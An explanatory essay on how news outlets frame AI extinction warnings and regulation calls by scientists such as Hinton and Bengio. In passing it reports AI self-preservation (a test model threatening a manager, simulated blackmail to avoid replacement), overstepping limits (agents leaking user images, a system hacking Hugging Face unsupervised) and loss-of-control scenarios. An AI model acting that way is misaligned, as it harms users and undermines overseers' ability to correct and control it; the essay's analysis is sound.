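# News coverage of AI catastrophe warnings and of the scientists who call for regulation

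## What framing means and what counts as a speculative catastrophe claim

A catastrophe claim is a statement that artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or end the human species, either because people use it as a weapon or because its makers can no longer stop it. News outlets regularly report such claims. Many of the best-known come from scientists who helped to build the technology and now want governments to regulate it. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) reports that AI companies were also increasing their own calls for a slowdown by September 2026. Because no such catastrophe has happened, readers cannot check a report against the event. They can judge it only by what it says about who made the claim, how sure they were, and what evidence they had.

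On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a stronger headline, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the New York Times, Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, began by saying that AI "might one day" threaten humanity's existence, but the headline said AI already posed the risk. Three days after the statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began a poll of 2,407 US adults. It estimated from the poll that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement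 and 26% disagreed, while 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement word for word to the European Parliament. Her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) also urged quick adoption of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and proposed a global scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

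The events in that sequence did not each cause the next. The people polled read the statement itself, so their answers provide little evidence about the effect of headlines. Von der Leyen also quoted the original wording, in support of a law the Commission had proposed well before the statement existed. The comparison with nuclear war, however, did affect how people responded. The signatories had asked for AI to rank alongside nuclear war as a priority, which is different from calling the two risks equally large, but some of the public took it as a claim about size. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common objection was that other problems mattered more, and many respondents specifically objected to the comparison.

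Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for groundbreaking work in AI. The press calls them the "godfathers of AI" because of that work, according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. Hinton left Google and signed the 2023 statement in the same month. Bengio also signed it, while LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed such warnings as overblown.

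### Frames

The standard account of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman gave frames four functions: they define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

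Two invented headlines about the 2023 statement show how far apart frames can lie when the event is the same.

| | "AI's inventors plead for global action to prevent extinction" | "Tech bosses warn of doomsday as their biased products go unchecked" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Future AI could wipe out humanity | AI systems on sale today treat people unfairly |
| Cause | The technology the inventors made | Companies, and the lack of anyone to check them |
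| Moral judgement | The inventors are acting responsibly; delay would be reckless | The warning is hypocritical |
| Remedy | Governments act together | Regulators inspect existing products |

An editor could defend either headline, since company heads and pioneers of the field signed, and several researchers told the BBC that biased systems worried them more than extinction. But readers who saw only one headline would get a different idea of what had happened, and of what governments should do about it, from readers who saw only the other.

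A text need not perform all four functions, and the statement performs about two. It defines a problem and judges its seriousness by ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction or recommend a particular policy. Journalists tend to fill such gaps. The first sentence of Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) added a cause, that AI models could soon be smarter and more powerful than people, and a remedy, that "it is time to impose limits". Both additions had some basis. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, asked for "guardrails" in the press release. But more than 350 people had signed the statement, and a listener could easily think that all of them had signed a call for limits.

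Entman's best evidence that such wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. The experiment isolates the effect of framing because the facts stayed the same. News stories about AI that differ in framing usually differ in their factual claims too, so it helps to distinguish a change in emphasis from a change in what the story asserts.

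Coverage of one day in November 2026 shows both a difference in framing and a change in the claim itself. Hinton joined European leaders in Dublin on 13 November for an informal summit on AI. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) presented the day as a discussion of how Europe could build an AI industry responsibly. Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, led the Irish Examiner's report with the danger, and the headline kept Hinton's condition: "if artificial intelligence cannot be controlled". Those two stories differ in frame, and both could be accurate. The Turkish headline of *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) was that control of AI could be lost in three years. The Danish headline of *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) was that AI *will kill us* in three years. The Danish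 headline makes a different claim, with certainty in place of possibility and death in place of loss of control. Under the Danish photograph, Hinton is quoted as saying something far milder, that these things are becoming smarter than us and we really ought to worry.

Adding a sceptic lower down does not necessarily correct a story's frame. Entman argued that journalists can follow every rule of objectivity and still let one interpretation dominate, because scattered opposing facts do not give readers an equally noticeable rival account. The BBC's report of the 2023 statement is a fair test of this. The BBC gave LeCun and other critics a good deal of room and mentioned early on that others thought the fears overblown, but the headline and opening sentence were about extinction. An analysis of the text cannot show how many readers took away the critics' version. Entman also noted that people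 bring their own frames to a story, and that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anybody.

### Agenda-setting

Framing concerns which side of a subject the news shows. Agenda-setting is the effect of how much the news covers a subject. Heavy coverage makes people think the subject is important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

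McCombs and Shaw quoted Cohen's line in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* and carried out a first test of it. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. They found an almost perfect correlation (0.967) between the issues the media emphasised in their major items and the issues voters thought important.

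McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect. The comparison covered only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and it matched voters as a group with the media as a group, without tracing what any one person had read. Editors may also have been following the public's concerns. Researchers have since widened the idea, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described a field that had moved from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their particular attributes, which brings it close to framing.

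The BBC observed in May 2023 that coverage of the "existential" threat from AI had snowballed since March, when an open letter called for a halt to the next generation of systems. If agenda-setting operates here, more people should come to rank AI among the important problems of the day, even if few of them believe the warnings. Rethink Priorities surveys in April and June 2023 found almost no change in how much people worried about AI in daily life. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than an April one, where 50% would mean no change. This is only weak evidence against agenda-setting, because worrying about AI is different from thinking it important.

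### Four kinds of statement

News stories about dangerous AI often run together four kinds of statement that need quite different evidence.

A report of harm that has already occurred differs from a speculative catastrophe claim. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) sets out Hinton's views on human extinction. Beside it, Fortune's website listed a story that rogue OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A reporter can check a story like that against company records and with the people affected, but has no comparable way to check a claim about extinction.

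Behaviour seen in a test belongs in a separate category. Suppose testers give an AI model an imaginary company's email account and information that a manager plans to switch the model off, and it drafts a threat to the manager. The behaviour is real, and other testers can try to reproduce it, but the manager is fictional and the test does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. A headline such as "AI blackmails boss" would present the test as actual harm.

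Forecasts depend on systems that do not exist yet. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, an adviser on AI to the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, said in June 2023 that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". A forecast with a date is better than one without because people can check it later. This one is still hard to score because Clifford was describing what AI could be capable of. The two years ended in June 2025, and the absence of a massacre by then does not settle whether AI had that capability.

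A scenario makes the weakest claim of all, because it is meant to show what is conceivable. Planners use scenarios to prepare for several possible futures, and need not think any one of them likely. The British government published a set of "plausible" scenarios for AI up to 2030. In one, terrorist groups try to use AI to develop biological weapons, and in another, unemployment sets off a public backlash. Officials stressed that the contents were not government policy. City AM's *No10* reported them under a headline that the government could not rule out an "existential threat" to humanity. The headline is correct, but "cannot rule out" applies equally to a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

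Forecasts and scenarios about AI catastrophe are speculative because nobody has observed the outcome, and the case for it rests on argument and on extrapolation from present systems. A speculative claim can still be true. An engineer's warning that a bridge will fall is speculative until it falls, but the engineer may be right. Speculative claims also vary in strength, since some extrapolate a short way from something already measured and others rest on a chain of assumptions.

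Claims also move between the kinds as the technology changes. When the 2023 statement appeared, the claim that an AI agent might act against its developer's wishes and harm users was largely a forecast. By September 2026 Fortune had reported a small case of this, but the much larger claim that such systems could destroy humanity remained a forecast. Objections also become outdated. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the BBC in the months around the statement that "current AI" was nowhere near capable enough for the disaster scenarios. He was judging the systems of the time, so a journalist who reprints his comment in 2026 as a judgement about AI in general changes its meaning.

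### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophe claims also differ in whether people or AI systems would cause the deaths. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example in a biological attack. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Hinton's argument in Ma's article is about loss of control, and nobody in it has to intend harm. Someone gives a capable system a goal, the system works out subgoals, or intermediate steps towards that goal, and one of those steps might involve getting rid of people, because the system is pursuing the goal and not human well-being.

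In Entman's terms, the two claims attribute catastrophe to different causes and so point to different remedies. A government can try to prevent misuse by restricting who gets access to a powerful model or to the materials for a weapon. Such restrictions do little if the AI system is itself the danger. The remedies then lie in how companies train and test their systems, and in whether they build them. The relevant evidence also differs, since a study of whether AI helps a novice make a pathogen bears on misuse but provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

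Reports often blur the line, sometimes because the speaker did. In the same interview, Clifford talked about cyber and biological weapons and about "very powerful" systems that people might struggle to control. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) mentions in a single sentence that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of bioweapons made by malign actors and of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity. Some dangers fit neither heading well. The BBC's list of the Center for AI Safety's scenarios included "enfeeblement", in which humans grow dependent on AI without anyone attacking or any system disobeying.

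Sunak distinguished misuse of AI from loss of control in an October 2023 speech, which he began by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (official text in Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He listed the misuses (chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud) before turning to loss of control, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" (transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). He quoted the 2023 statement and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now. The GB News report, *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* (Cooke, 2023), led with extinction, in capitals, and put chemical weapons and terror attacks after it. Two sentences in, Cooke quoted Sunak on "extreme cases" but left out "most unlikely".

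## Scientists who helped build AI as news sources

Sunak was repeating a warning first made by scientists, some of whom had helped build the systems they were warning about. To find out how dangerous AI is, reporters often call someone who builds it, although they could call biologists, military planners, sociologists or people who have lost out because of an automated decision. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), a Canadian journalist asks who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

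Besides their expertise, scientists who helped build AI appeal to journalists because they appear to speak against their own interest when they warn about it. Courts give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, because people seldom invent them, and a scientist who calls his own life's work dangerous seems credible for the same reason. Such warnings also fit a story of regret that readers know from the atomic scientists. The Center for AI Safety quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer in its press release for the 2023 statement. These scientists often have a label, too, such as "Godfather of AI", which establishes their authority in three words. Headline writers can use it without explaining neural networks, the brain-inspired systems that learn from examples and underlie today's AI.

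Improve the News' *"Godfather of AI" Quits Google, Warns About Dangers of AI* gave two opposing interpretations of Hinton's departure from Google. One treated his warning as evidence of danger, saying that when the godfather starts to warn the public, "you know the situation is serious". The other was that any pioneer of a revolutionary technology would naturally worry, and that the benefits far outweigh the risks.

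Reporters may feel a warning is more useful to the public than praise. Ryan Heath, then at the news site Axios, said in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI".

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had worked part-time on AI at Google for a decade, according to CNN. He told the company in March 2023 that he was leaving and later spoke with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. On 1 May the New York Times published Cade Metz's interview with Hinton, who was 75, under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead".

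The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduced parts of the article. Hinton's immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. He based his longer-range worry on extrapolation, telling Metz to compare the technology of five years earlier with that of 2023 and "take the difference and propagate it forwards".

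Hinton objected to the article on the day it appeared, writing on Twitter that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". The Times had given nearly the same reason in its tweet about the interview, that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI, and the article reported his view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before. Hinton soon played the complaint down. "Maybe I over-reacted," he wrote, adding that he was "just correcting a nuance".

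Hinton's motive for leaving Google matters to a reader deciding how much weight to give him. Someone who resigns to criticise an employer may have seen wrongdoing that outsiders have not. Hinton denied that this was his motive, and he was offering an opinion about a whole technology, based mostly on things other researchers could see too. CNN's report included his correction. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* said he left "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create", which at least did not single out Google. GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* later called him a "whistleblower", a word that fits the motive he had denied. Google had little to rebut. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) quoted a statement by its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, that the company was still learning about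 emerging risks "while also innovating boldly".

Some outlets made Hinton's regret sound stronger when they retold the story. The Times reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and Popular Science kept "a part of him". Fortune (2023) dropped that qualifier and wrote that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". Hinton had added that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. When an interviewer for the Nobel Prize's website asked him in December 2024 what he could have done differently, he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, which is a much smaller regret than regretting the work itself.

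Hinton's departure counts as testimony against interest because he gave up a post at one of the richest companies in the world, but its significance is easy to overrate because he was past the usual retirement age. Jacob Coxon, who was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning, arguably gave up more.

### From the Nobel Prize to 2026

In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on neural networks. Both men warned that their discoveries carried profound risk, according to a photo caption in Lichtenberg (2026), *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*. The prize was for past discoveries and has no bearing on whether Hinton's forecasts are right, but journalists could now cite it as a second credential alongside his nickname, the "godfather of AI". CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey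 Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* opened with the phone call in which he learned he had won.

The fullest record of Hinton's views from that period is the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that the Nobel organisation recorded on 6 December 2024. Hinton separated short-term risks, in which people misuse AI, from the longer-term risk of AI taking over. His examples of misuse were job losses that widen the gap between rich and poor, fake videos in elections, cyber-attacks and the design of new viruses. He also called it crazy to publish the weights of large models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who has them can adapt the model for an attack. He was less worried than other people about biased systems, because researchers can freeze a model and measure its bias.

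He said bluntly that he did not know whether AI would take over. Anyone who says it will all be fine is crazy, he said, and "anybody who says they're inevitably going to take over, they're crazy too". He guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within about four to 19 years. Because of this uncertainty, he said, scientists should do a lot of basic research now on whether people can stay in control.

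Later that month, Hinton said on BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades. The figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation. It leaves at least an 80% chance that AI will not cause human extinction in that period, yet the GZERO text describes Hinton as warning that the technology "will displace millions of jobs and eventually destroy humanity itself". The text later raises the question of whether people could avoid the worst case, so an attentive reader might notice that "will" was too strong.

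In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Hinton was "probably more worried" than when he left Google, because AI had progressed faster than he had expected. In March 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Hinton's complaint that companies were focused on short-term profits instead of the endgame. He told a conference in Geneva in the spring that it remained unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Channel 8's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns* reported that he told lawmakers at a legislative summit in Chicago about simulations in which AI models devised blackmail plots to avoid replacement. He also told them that medical AI already matched or outperformed human diagnosis.

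His position changed less over these two years than the headlines suggest. He is confident that AI will become smarter than people, and says leading researchers hardly disagree about this, but he is openly unsure what will happen afterwards. Lichtenberg's headline, that the new beings will be "much smarter than us, and soon", was about the prediction he is confident of, and the Danish headline after the Dublin summit was about what happens afterwards.

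### What the scientists ask for

Hinton wants governments to regulate AI. On the radio programme where he gave his 10% to 20% estimate, he said that only regulation could force big companies to do more safety research, and *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* put his call for regulation in its headline. According to an AFP report in Digital Journal (2026), he argued in Geneva that regulation is closer to a car's steering, though opponents describe it as the brake and unregulated AI as the accelerator. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he said. In 2023, he also urged governments to commit to not building battlefield robots.

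Anyone can compare news reports with three joint texts to see how much of the scientists' requests for regulation the reports include.

The longest is an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk were among the signatories. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable. If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also had a list of requests to policymakers, which included:

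- new regulatory authorities for AI, and tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power;
- watermarks to tell real material from synthetic;
- auditing and certification, with liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for safety research.

None of this, the letter explained, meant "a pause on AI development in general".

KSL's *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, a Reuters story, reported most of the letter's central request accurately, but it covered the regulatory programme in half a sentence and left out the government moratorium. It also described the pause as lasting until outside experts had audited the new rules, which is more open-ended than what the letter requested. Fortune (2023) called the request a moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems", and its opening did not mention the GPT-4 threshold. Within days the institute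 had to explain, in the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research. Dandurand and two colleagues, who criticised news reports for their "alarmist tropes", also described the letter as calling for "a six-month ban on AI development".

Some reporters made the opposite error with the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which recommends no policy. They attributed one to it, as the American public radio network NPR did in a report that MPR News carried. In October 2023 Fortune (2023) wrote that the signatories had been "calling for urgent regulation of AI", and then quoted the sentence itself. CNN's media newsletter described the signatories as "pleading for policymakers to erect some guardrails". Many of them did want that, and some said so elsewhere. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) was more useful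 to readers because it reported the preamble, in which the organisers said they aimed to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe risks and to open up discussion.

The third text is the 30-word statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry and the American conservative commentator Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". O'Brien (2025) quoted the whole statement in an Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Fortune ran the same story as *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), with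 the words "before it destroys the world" also in the headline. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gave only the condition about scientists in its opening. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) opened with a ban on "research" and mentioned neither condition there.

The table compares five of these reports with the texts they covered.

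| Report | Policy request | Conditions | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSL on the March 2023 letter | Keeps the pause, shrinks the regulatory list, drops the government moratorium | Keeps the GPT-4 threshold and outside audit | Keeps six months, drops "at least" |
| BBC on the May 2023 statement | None in the original, none added | None in the original | None in the original, none added |
| MPR News on the May 2023 statement | Adds a call for limits | None in the original | Adds "soon" |
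| CNN on the May 2023 statement | Adds "baseline regulations" | None in the original | Adds "before it is too late" |
| O'Brien on the October 2025 statement | Keeps the prohibition | Keeps both | Keeps "in the coming decade", from the preamble |

Five reports are too few to show how often journalists make each kind of change, but they suggest that the length of a text affects what journalists leave out. O'Brien could print 30 words in full, including the conditions, but journalists had to shorten a letter of several hundred words, and they mostly cut the details of the regulation.

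Blunt words like "ban" sometimes come from reporters' sources. Russell wrote that the 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes both Russell's denial and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that "experts want to ban it". In the same release, Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he does not want it stopped for good. Journalists would have had a better story if they had asked each signatory what they thought they had signed, instead of writing about the prince.

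Russell proposes a licensing regime for AI like those for aviation, medicine and water supply, where companies generally have to satisfy a regulator before they can operate. AFP reported the proposal in September 2026, in a story that Geo News published as *Doomsday tech* (2026). Russell also told AFP that his existential fears did not concern current systems, and that human misuse was the higher risk over the next year or two. The licensing proposal comes near the end of the article, while the headline question is whether AI could "really kill us all". In the line beneath the headline, a computer science professor says that AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war.

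Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and a second followed in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its account of expert opinion is less dramatic than a warning from a "godfather of AI", but it tells readers much more about what scientists think. On loss of control, the 2025 edition found experts divided. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought the stakes high enough to justify attention.

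### The same scientists as promoters

Hinton and Bengio were familiar names in Canadian newspapers well before they became known for their warnings about AI. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles about AI that five Canadian publications (La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's) ran between 2012 and 2021. They used software to identify the people and organisations named in the articles and to sort the articles by theme. They also interviewed 14 journalists.

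Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 articles. If that count covers the full collection, he appeared in about one article in 21. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than Bengio, Hinton and two other Canadian AI figures, Joëlle Pineau and Jean-François Gagné. Hinton appeared more in the English-language papers and Bengio in the French. Among critical voices, the physicist Stephen Hawking had the most mentions, with 71. No researcher from the field that studies AI critically had more than 40.

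Almost none of this coverage was about catastrophe. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages, and one journalist estimated that reporters present new technologies in a "wow" way 90% of the time. On 20 April 2023, Dandurand and two colleagues described Hinton, Bengio and Pineau as advocates for developing and deploying AI, with a vested interest in its success. Eleven days later, the Times published Hinton's warning. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and Dandurand and colleagues saw the same problem in coverage of the letter, where a few computer scientists were again setting public expectations of AI.

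The study's name-finding software counts a passing mention the same as a long interview and can't tell praise from criticism, so the picture of the scientists as promoters depends on the researchers' reading and the study's interviews. Calling the scientists "over-represented" also requires a standard, and nobody has worked out how often a newspaper ought to mention the leading researcher in a field. Still, the gap between nearly 500 and 40 is too large for most minor objections to matter. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* presents the Canadian findings alongside similar ones from Britain.

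The study suggests that these scientists gained their standing during a decade in which journalists treated them as authorities on AI, mostly in stories about its promise. They already had that standing when their message changed. This makes it harder to argue that newsrooms sought them out because they were alarming. It also means that readers in 2023 were hearing from people whom the press had chosen for reasons other than skill at forecasting disasters.

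### What building AI qualifies someone to forecast

An argument from authority is reasonable when the authority's expertise covers the question and other experts broadly agree, but neither condition fully holds for AI catastrophe.

People who build AI know how companies train the systems, what the systems could do last year, and how well current methods of controlling them work. On those points they deserve more trust than almost anyone, but they still know less about their systems than a bridge engineer, who can calculate a load, knows about a bridge. Hinton told the Nobel interviewer that a neural network extracts its structure from data, so nobody programmed the finished system and nobody knows exactly how it works.

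A forecast of mass death also requires judging whether companies would release a dangerous system, whether people would notice the danger and switch it off, and whether an attack with a virus or a weapon could kill on that scale. These are questions about business, government, biology and war. Training neural networks doesn't prepare someone to answer them, so an AI builder's opinion on them may be no better than a well-informed outsider's.

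Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. He told NPR in 2023 that he had long thought AI would take 30 to 50 years to outperform its creators, but now thought it might take only five, so by his own account he had underestimated its pace. In 2016, however, he overestimated how soon AI would replace radiologists. He said people should stop training them because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. He predicted AI's abilities more accurately than he predicted how institutions would respond, and a catastrophe forecast depends on both.

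Some admirers point out that Hinton was right about neural networks when nearly everybody in computer science thought them hopeless. That is a good reason to listen to him, but a weak reason to believe him on a different question. Hinton himself gives this caution about ideas that seem right to you and contradict what everyone else believes, saying that "most ideas you have like that, you are wrong".

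Other scientists who helped build AI disagree with him. LeCun, who won the same Turing Award for the same body of work, wrote in 2023 that AI researchers' most common reaction to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". He has argued that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build limits into the goals of future systems. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, said of the pause letter that such statements are "meant to raise hype", and asked for more transparency from researchers instead of a pause. In 2026 Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the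 situation was still controllable, though he also wanted governments to regulate.

Some of this dissent is now dated, including Narayanan's comment on "current AI". Ng was talking about the AI of 2015, and Björklund about the AI of March 2023. By September 2026, AFP was reporting that OpenAI technology, operating outside human supervision, had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Such news has less bearing on LeCun's argument about goals, because that argument concerns how engineers will design future systems.

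Two of the three scientists who shared a prize for their work on AI think it might kill everyone, and the third's confidence that it won't is not enough to dismiss their warning. But because the three disagree, readers can't infer how serious the danger is from the eminence of the source, which is the inference Improve the News described. The singular nickname "the godfather of AI" makes that inference easier. In a headline it nearly always means Hinton, and a reader has no reason to suspect that there are three godfathers and that one of them thinks the other two are wrong.

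### Who gets left out

Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender had a different complaint about the builders' warnings. All three are computer scientists or linguists who study AI, and they co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, which the pause letter cited in support. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported their objections nine days after the letter's date. Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, said the letter set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. In a joint reply to the letter, Gebru, Mitchell and Bender argued that the people AI affects most should have a say in the debate, including gig workers, artists, immigrants who face automated border controls, and the workers who filter disturbing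 material out of AI systems.

Journalists keep calling the same few professors. Dandurand and two colleagues criticised this reliance in coverage of the letter. They thought the coverage overshadowed documented harms such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. They urged newsrooms to find other sources, and noted that social scientists were "conspicuous in their absence".

Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors endorsed the letter. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. CNN's newsletter argued that newsrooms were giving the extinction warning too little attention, since some major outlets had not put the May 2023 statement on their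 home pages.

The Canadian counts show that critical researchers and social scientists were already scarce in the coverage between 2012 and 2021, when the scientists who helped build AI were mostly praising it. Warnings of catastrophe therefore cannot have caused that scarcity. They may have prolonged it, but that is harder to test.

Quoting a wider range of sources would not necessarily reduce talk of catastrophe. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher who objected to how the pause letter used her work, had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters. A reporter who interviewed her instead of Hinton would still have had a catastrophe warning to report, but it would have been about existing systems that readers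 could examine.

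## Who gains from catastrophe warnings

A warning about AI from someone who builds it is persuasive partly because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Critics of the AI companies doubt that it does, arguing that a firm which calls its product dangerous enough to end civilisation is also telling customers and investors how powerful the product is. Several writers made this argument in September and October 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

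### The sales-pitch argument

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that AI is extremely expensive to build, that its business model is still speculative, and that investors will profit only if people use AI in nearly everything they do. People will do that only if they think AI is very good, and a warning that it could kill everyone implies that it is, since something able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Serazio also points out that the pause letter of March 2023 contained much the same warnings, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

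When he wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering a stock-market listing. Anthropic went first, and OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in November, at a price above its announced range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The extinction talk of September did not scare investors away. It is harder to say whether it attracted them, because the company's revenue could also have done so, and Ortutay listed a possible regulatory crackdown and public hostility to AI among investors' worries.

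Other critics are blunter. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws, and distances executives from their own bad choices. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour adds that insiders who say their work could end the world are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry imposed the whole story. He says the companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so when insiders issue a warning, journalists assume they know best.

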